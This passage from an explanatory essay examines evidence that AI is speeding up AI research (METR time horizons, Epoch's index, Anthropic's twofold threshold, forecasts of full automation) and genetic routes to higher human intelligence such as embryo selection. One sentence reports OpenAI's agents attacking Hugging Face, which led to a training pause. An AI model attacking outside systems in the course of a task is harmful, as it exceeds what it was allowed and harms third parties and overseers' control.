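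A lower figure also weakens the estimated feedback loop. For acceleration to sustain itself, research productivity must rise by 15 per cent for each ECI point. The fourfold gain over 16 points implied a rise of about 9 per cent per point. A 2.5-fold gain over the same 16 points implies 6 per cent, or about 3 per cent after allowing for computing power with Greenblatt's formula.

These averages may understate how strong the loop is now, because most of the growth is recent. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, so its tendency to write longer code probably explains little of the later growth. In Kwa's simplest model, these figures correspond to research gains of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times. The loop seems to have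 started weak and become much stronger within a few months.

### Forecasts of full automation

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up researchers under close human oversight, then handles parts of projects on its own, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. One academic expected that people would then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

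The participants accepted that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This difference is hard to interpret because company researchers have seen more of what the newest systems can do, but also have careers and money tied to the idea that these systems will keep improving.

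The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 researchers they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people, but they counted a system as automating AI research if it could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Claude and its rivals seem to meet that second condition already, though none can run the whole cycle.

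Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away. These forecasts are also goals, and people raising money to reach a goal have reason to sound confident.

Chan and colleagues report some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. They expect much more automation over the next few years and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Their forecast depends on recent trends continuing. A system that can complete a well-defined project of several months might still be unable to decide which project to start.

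Epoch AI points out that extrapolations of this kind rely on tasks that are easy to measure, such as training a small model to a target score. A researcher may have to coordinate five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. If the tasks that nobody has measured are also the hardest to automate, the predicted dates will be too early. The dates could also be too late, because AI systems might improve AI in ways that don't resemble human research, and might never need to master some of the tasks on Epoch's list.

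Anthropic thinks AI's judgement might not improve with more data and computing power, which could stall progress until somebody has a new idea. Shortages of chips or electricity could also stall it. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving. It thinks the most likely outcome is a middle course, in which AI does most of the work but people still choose the direction and judge the results.

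Short-term forecasts of productivity are easier to check. METR's survey respondents expected AI to raise the value of their work 2.5-fold by March 2027. Kwa thinks researchers at Anthropic could reach a 3.5-fold gain within about a year, which would essentially require AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding. On Greenblatt's formula, that would double the speed of research while people still did most of the choosing and judging.

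Acceleration could therefore become substantial well before full automation. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk assessment for overlooking this possibility. Outsiders may find it hard to see when this happens. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. Their most common reason was competitive advantage, since a company that sells its best research system also speeds up its rivals. Ten also mentioned that serving customers uses computing power that could go into research. Others expected the need for revenue to force companies to release their systems, since a laboratory that keeps raising billions of dollars has to show investors something it can sell.

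## How fast AI is improving

If AI is speeding up AI research, AI models should be improving faster than they used to. Checking this requires a measure that can compare models released several years apart. Ordinary tests rarely can, because scores often go from almost all wrong to almost all right within a year or two. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) are both meant to avoid this problem.

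### How METR measures a time horizon

METR grades tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. Some take seconds, such as identifying which of four file names belongs to a script. Others take a working day, such as getting a program for testing trading strategies to run 30 times as fast. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times.

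Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the team fitted a curve to each model's results:

odds of success = (time horizon / human time for the task)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and k describes how steeply success falls. The odds are 1, a 50 per cent chance of success, on a task that takes people as long as the model's time horizon. METR also publishes a stricter time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon.

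Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour and an 80 per cent horizon of 12 minutes. The same curve gives it a 20 per cent chance of completing a five-hour task. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean people can rely on the model for an hour's work. The hour refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long it takes the model.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
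| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. A correction in March lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

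### Competing doubling times

METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold), so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months, or about 7-fold growth a year.

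The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR switched to a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

When a task takes people ten times as long, how much harder it is for AI depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for them than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

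This probably makes 2024 look faster than it was. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o, in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling roughly every 80 days. But most of that growth was in the easy range of task lengths. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 110 days.

The newest models are the hardest to measure. To find a model's 50 per cent point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, but the 2026 models can do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record, therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

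METR's estimates of AI time horizons are already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over that year, horizons doubled about every five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, or about every two months if it was 66 hours.

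### From test tasks to real work

How long a task takes a human depends heavily on who does it. On METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a capable outsider two hours might take a maintainer ten or twenty minutes.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are also unlike real jobs, because they don't require working with other people and mistakes rarely have consequences. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. These differences are a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of somebody's job, but they are a weaker objection to the growth rate. If the human times were all five times too long, the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse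 on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

METR has since tested models on harder, less tidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended work, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

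### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI compares models using benchmark scores rather than the time humans take to complete tasks. Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks, few of which cover every model. It then estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

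In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 scores 125.8 (March 2023), OpenAI's o1 142.3 (December 2024), GPT-5 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra 167 (September 2026). Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rise was about 16 points a year, so the rate has been fairly steady since it increased in 2024.

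AI progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and compared how well each trend predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

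The two measures roughly agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam offers a rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 8 points a year means one every 7.5 months, which is close to METR's older trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured.

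### From near zero to near full marks

Progress looks more dramatic on single benchmarks. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which has research-level mathematics problems, the best AI score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, the first with 50 problems and the second with a corrected set of 43. Epoch issued the corrected set after an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

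ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The best score at its launch in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent from the same day in September. The scores differ because the model played through different software, known as a harness. For the higher score, the harness included features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure.

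Even on an unchanged test, scores can jump like this without a sudden leap in ability. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for years and then solve nearly all of them within a short time. The ECI largely avoids this effect by combining benchmarks of different difficulty.

AI may be improving unusually fast at hacking. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the latest models did better on its cyber tasks than expected from the earlier trend. An attack on a test system either works or fails, so hacking is one of the narrow, easily checked skills that could improve much faster than other skills.

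### More compute or better algorithms

Both more training compute and more efficient algorithms have raised these scores. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ by a factor of almost five.

| Source of the estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known inventions, 2012–2023 |
| Record times for matching GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | One small model's level, since 2019 |
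| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3-fold | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Doubling time used by Chan and colleagues | 6.3-fold | Recent training efficiency |
| Higher estimate in Cunningham and colleagues | 10-fold | The whole development process |

The threefold figure is best treated as a historical estimate, because the period it covers ended before reasoning models appeared. Most higher estimates are more recent or include later rounds of training.

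The difference matters because progress moved from one stage of training to another. In late 2026, OpenAI published how well its models predict text after the first round of training alone. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A measure based only on the first round would have shown almost no progress at OpenAI in the period when the ECI began to rise nearly twice as fast. However, OpenAI tested the models on little text, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

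Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If better algorithms also tripled efficiency each year, the combined effect was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year, and algorithms contributed a little over 40 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be about a third using Gundlach and colleagues' figure and about 60 per cent using the tenfold estimate.

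Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 2.7-fold gain corresponds to 6.5 points on the ECI, so these sums can be checked against the index. A 12- to 15-fold annual gain implies a rise of 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the 14 to 16 of recent years. Tenfold algorithmic progress would imply at least 24 points a year, which seems too high. But the 12- to 15-fold gain would also have implied 16 to 18 points a year before 2024, when the index rose by about 8 a year, so its rough match with recent years may be luck.

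Part of the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Developers could increase the compute for this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget, so the post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

### Steady growth and acceleration

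Exponential growth looks like acceleration on a chart with a linear scale, even though the growth rate is constant. If a model's time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months, it will reach 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. That is a gain of 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second.

If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 10 hours after one year and about 400 after two. The two cases differ by only 2 hours after one year, much less than the uncertainty in METR's value for a single recent model, but they are easy to tell apart after two years.

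On the ECI, steady progress appears as a straight line and accelerating progress as a line that keeps getting steeper. A single bend, like the one in 2024, shows a move from one steady rate to a faster one, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, especially when a new training method explains the bend.

AI could be contributing to progress even if the trend is a straight line. If ideas are getting harder to find or some other input is growing more slowly, AI's help may be keeping the line straight. Identifying AI's effect requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it.

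### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has set a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company reaches it when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff.

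METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

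METR roughly attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI, so AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa calculated a figure of 1.7 from quite different data, the amount of code at Anthropic.

On these central figures, Anthropic's overall pace has roughly doubled, but AI's contribution is still less than twofold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks the company has already crossed its threshold. The ranges are wide enough to allow either conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August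 had understated the acceleration.

The published evidence is too thin to support METR's conclusion on its own. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of what METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement, though METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in the report's favour. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help others go faster.

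The index is uncertain evidence of a speed-up. According to Infobae, METR warns that it covers tasks with easily checked results and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The result also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic had put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a jump equal to about five months of progress, but the later Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend. thezvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

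Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, partly because others have already shown what works. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't fully rebut that finding, because a laboratory can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

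OpenAI's figures support Naam's caution. On the company's internal version of the ECI, progress since August 2025 has averaged 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17 per cent faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if such use were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores should have risen much faster. Anthropic may get more from its agents, or it may have had more catching up to do. Catching up ends once a company is in front, so another year of scores should help to decide between these explanations.

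AI is probably now speeding up research at Anthropic substantially, because the code counts and METR's inside view give similar figures. The evidence that AI is also accelerating progress at the industry's frontier is much weaker. Neither set of data shows a growth rate that keeps rising year after year, as a self-sustaining loop would produce.

### Success on real research tasks

Naam's larger complaint is that benchmark trends don't carry over to research inside the laboratories. He estimates from company records that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 per cent success. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous and impossible requests. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's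 trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to show that AI agents are improving quickly. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's percentages can reconcile most of this. The fitted 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month and extends the curve well below the shortest tasks. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

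Both trends matter for the software loop. A researcher who checks the results can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time on a three-hour task. Without a person to catch mistakes, a ten-step project with 80 per cent reliability at each step would succeed about one time in ten. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against full automation soon than against a growing speed-up with people still in charge.

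### Pauses and withheld models

Several interruptions complicate the 2026 figures. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

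The short pauses would hardly show on the ECI. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about 0.6 points, less than the difference between many neighbouring models. Withholding releases has a larger effect. If a company withholds its best model for three months, the public record falls nearly 4 points behind that model.

A flat stretch in the public scores for late 2026 would be poor evidence that the loop is weak, since companies could be delaying releases out of caution. A burst of releases in early 2027 could then make the loop look strong. Internal scores dated by when training finished would avoid both problems, but outsiders see only what companies choose to publish.

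## Raising human intelligence through genetics

In a genetic version of Good's loop, the improved designers are people. Parents would use genetic methods to have more intelligent children, some of whom would become geneticists and develop better methods, giving the next generation a larger advantage. Companies already sell a weak form of the first step, but the later steps depend on how much the methods can achieve and how long each generation takes.

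### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce makes the most ambitious case for this route in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He concedes that choosing or editing the genes of each new generation would be slow. The gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" to build up, which he doesn't count as an explosion.

He therefore relies on adults who edit their own genes. They would start with single genes, then edit clusters, and eventually change hundreds, and every improvement in their thinking would help them find the next one. "Narrow" AI would simulate the effects of each change beforehand, so their editing would improve as AI improved. Only a few of these "biohackers" would need to understand the genome in detail, because everyone else could use their software.

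Pearce's main example is a 1999 experiment in which Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same change could add a pain-dulling variant of another gene. He admits that the complications would grow quickly as people combined more changes, and expects powerful computers to help.

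Computers can't replace testing, though. Pearce accepts that randomised trials in people would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most of them, so he expects biohackers to experiment on themselves without permission. But someone who changes ten genes and feels sharper can't tell which change helped, or whether one will cause harm in twenty years.

Pearce also thinks that digital computers are not conscious and that "full-spectrum" superintelligence requires consciousness. Even if he is right, AI software could improve itself, because finding a better training method doesn't seem to require consciousness. Pearce himself notes that people can copy, edit and test software quickly and cheaply. An AI that could predict how hundreds of genetic changes would affect an adult brain would probably already have sped up AI research.

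### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is much less ambitious. Doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in the laboratory (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF) and let the embryos grow for a few days. A technician removes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* describes how clinics first used these tests to avoid diseases caused by a single gene, and later to find embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes.

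Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each variant goes with higher results. Adding up an embryo's variants, weighted by these estimates, gives its polygenic score. The parents then have the highest-scoring embryo implanted first. On average, its advantage over a randomly chosen embryo from the same couple is

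expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread of predicted scores among sibling embryos

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The spread is the standard deviation of the siblings' predicted scores, in IQ points.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples, using a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). With that figure, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points.

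Karavani, Zuk and colleagues found a much smaller gain with a real polygenic score in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They combined the genomes of young Greek men to simulate the embryos of 500 couples, then ranked the embryos using the best data then available. The top-ranked embryo was only about 3 IQ points above the average in a group of ten, and about 2.5 in a group of five.

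The two results differ because the predictors do. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary only half as much (in variance) as those of unrelated people. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, which gives

spread among siblings = 15 × √(share of IQ variance the score explains / 2)

Karavani and colleagues' score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ, so the spread was 2.2 points and the expected gain from ten embryos was 3.4, close to what they found. Shulman and Bostrom's gain of 11.5 points requires a spread of 7.5, and so a score that explains 50 per cent of the variance, far more than any score did in 2019. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variance in existing test scores, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points.

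The gain grows with the square root of the variance a score explains, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance. Adding embryos helps even less. Karavani and colleagues estimate that selecting from 1,000 embryos gives only 1.7 times the gain of selecting from ten. Calculating with the exact expected maximum for each number of embryos gives a ratio that is still only 2.1.

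The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, the score explains 15 per cent of the variance and average parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below the population average. The researchers also looked at 28 large families with adult children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

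### The predictors of 2025 and 2026

A widely used public score for intelligence still predicts only about 5 per cent of the variance, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. Newer scores appear to be much better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports one that explains 16.4 per cent of the variance in a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British research database. Using that figure in the formula gives a gain of 5 points when choosing among five embryos and 6.6 points when choosing among ten.

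The real gains are probably somewhat smaller, because scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* attributes this partly to the family environment. Parents who pass on helpful variants may also provide a home that helps their children learn, but that home would be the same whichever embryo they chose.

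*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates a similar gain of 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. It also notes that one person's scores on tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average, so parents might never notice a 6-point gain in their own child. This variation matters less for a whole generation, because random test errors largely cancel out across thousands of people, while a genetic gain would still raise the average.

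In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics advertised a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't screen would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is about 7 points. With five embryos, the gain is about 5 points.

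Nucleus claims that its score explains about 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings, after correcting for errors in the test. The formula then gives the same 7 points, so the company's figures are consistent with each other. But they rest on its own validation, which used one reasoning test and siblings of European ancestry. A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had called this kind of screening unproven and advised against using it in clinics.

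Nobody has been able to check such predictions against adults who were selected as embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the birth of the first baby selected using genetic scores for several traits to mid-2020, so that child is now about six.

Selection also loses much of its benefit in the clinic because the best embryo may not survive freezing or implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used records from two groups of IVF patients to estimate realistic gains of 0.4 and 0.7 IQ points with the genetic scores available in 2016, compared with a theoretical gain of about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos. If newer scores have doubled the theoretical gain, the same patients could expect about 0.8 and 1.4 points.

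Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* (2019) reports that British law allowed embryo screening only to prevent serious disease, while some other countries had no specific rules. Shai Carmi, one of Karavani's co-authors, said then that bigger gains for IQ might be possible in about 20 years, and if the new scores hold up, part of that improvement took seven years.

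### Many generations in a laboratory

Ordinary selection can only choose among the embryos one couple produces. Iterated embryo selection would breed several generations without waiting for anyone to be born. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with the first description of its current form, in 2009. In his and Bostrom's version, technicians would:

1. test a group of embryos and keep those with the highest scores;
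2. take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which would mature within six months;
3. combine the new sperm and eggs to make another group of embryos;
4. repeat the process until the gains are large, then implant the final embryos.

If each round of selection added 5 IQ points, ten rounds would add 50 points in five years, while families selecting once per generation would need about 250 years. The real gains would probably shrink as the favourable variants among the original donors became universal. The score might also stop predicting intelligence accurately for combinations of variants that no living person has, and nobody could find out until the children grew up.

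Shulman and Bostrom point out that breeding from a few embryos risks the usual harms of inbreeding. Avoiding them would require either many donors or devoting much of the selection to removing harmful variants. The children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which could deter parents.

Turning stem cells into working human eggs and sperm is the main technical obstacle. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which mostly reflects the science of 2016 and 2017, describes steady progress in rats and mice and some progress in human cells. It put iterated selection more than ten years away, possibly several decades, and estimated the cost at $1 million to $100 million. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* still lists growing eggs in the laboratory among the areas that need more talent and funding, though it expects that researchers could soon try some of the stronger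 methods in animals.

Laboratory-grown eggs would be useful even without repeated rounds of selection. If a couple could choose among 500 embryos using a score that explains 16.4 per cent of the variance, the formula gives a gain of about 13 IQ points. The children would still be fully related to their parents.

### Editing genes

Selection can use only the variants that the parents or donors already carry, while editing could add others. Karavani and colleagues mention that babies have already been born from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. But editing for intelligence is much harder than correcting a single faulty gene.

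Each gene edit would raise intelligence very little, and nobody knows which variants to change. A polygenic score can rank embryos using variants that tend to be inherited with the ones that affect the brain, but editing those variants would do nothing. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* adds that every edit risks causing unintended mutations, and that the methods available when it was written could safely make only a few different edits. Synthesizing whole chromosomes would avoid this limit, but the paper estimated that a full genome would cost about $1 billion and that the method was probably decades away.

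Editing an adult's genes means changing a vast number of brain cells instead of one embryo, and it may come too late for genes that act while the brain is developing. Tsien's mice are therefore weak evidence for Pearce's route, since they carried the extra gene copies from the start of life. They suggest that changing one gene can improve learning in an animal bred with the change. Pearce's route requires this to work repeatedly in an adult person, with hundreds of genes.

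### A loop that waits for children to grow up

Of the three tests for any route, generation time counts most clearly against genetics. An embryo usually takes 20 to 30 years to become a working scientist. An exceptional child might start at 16, but better genetics would not eliminate the delay.

| Method | Time to make the change | Time until the person can do research | One trip round the loop |
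|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting among a couple's embryos | Under a year | About 25 years | About 26 years |
| Ten rounds of iterated selection | About 5 years | About 25 years | About 30 years |
| Editing adults | Unknown | Little or none, if it works | Perhaps years, or decades with proper trials |

Iterated selection cuts the time needed to accumulate ten generations of genetic gains from about 250 years to five, but it makes the feedback loop slightly longer. The same scientists run all ten rounds without becoming more intelligent, so the loop closes only when the children grow up and improve the method themselves.

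Larger gains don't remove this limit. Suppose the first cohort is conceived in 2030 and does genetic research ten times as fast as anyone before it. Its members start work in 2055, and the first children to benefit from their discoveries start work in about 2080. An AI loop with a six-month cycle would complete 50 cycles between 2030 and 2055. Because the human cycle has a minimum length, Ord's result about generation times rules out an infinite value at any finite date.

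The strength of the genetic loop is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have measured it. Suppose, optimistically, that every child's IQ were 7 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If IQ follows a bell curve, the share of people above 145 would roughly quadruple. But according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about 10 per cent of American births. If only those children gained 7 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about a third, and most of them would not become geneticists.

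Those who did would soon run out of ways to improve ordinary selection. A perfect score would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 7 points to between 11 and 15, depending on how much of the variation in IQ is genetic. After that, selection might keep adding points each generation, but the gains would stop growing. Iterated selection and editing have more room for improvement, so any strong genetic loop would probably have to use one of them.

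Genetic methods therefore still have a long way to go, even though clinics can already select embryos. If laboratories could run iterated selection by 2036, ten rounds would take until 2041, and the resulting children would begin their careers in about 2066. Editing adults' genes could be faster in principle, but it is the furthest of the three methods from working.

### A few very able people

Genetic enhancement could affect an intelligence explosion even without creating its own feedback loop. Scientific progress depends heavily on exceptionally able people, and a modest rise in average intelligence greatly increases their number. If every child gained 7 IQ points, about six times as many people would have an IQ above 160. Iterated selection might raise intelligence much further, towards the population of unmatched ability that Bostrom imagined.

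Shulman and Bostrom note that developers could spread the fixed costs of iterated selection over many children, so a successful programme might produce thousands of people with enhanced intelligence at once. If Tadepalli is right that no number of weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, even a few hundred of these people could do work that would otherwise be impossible. They could also choose to work on AI or brain emulation instead of genetics.

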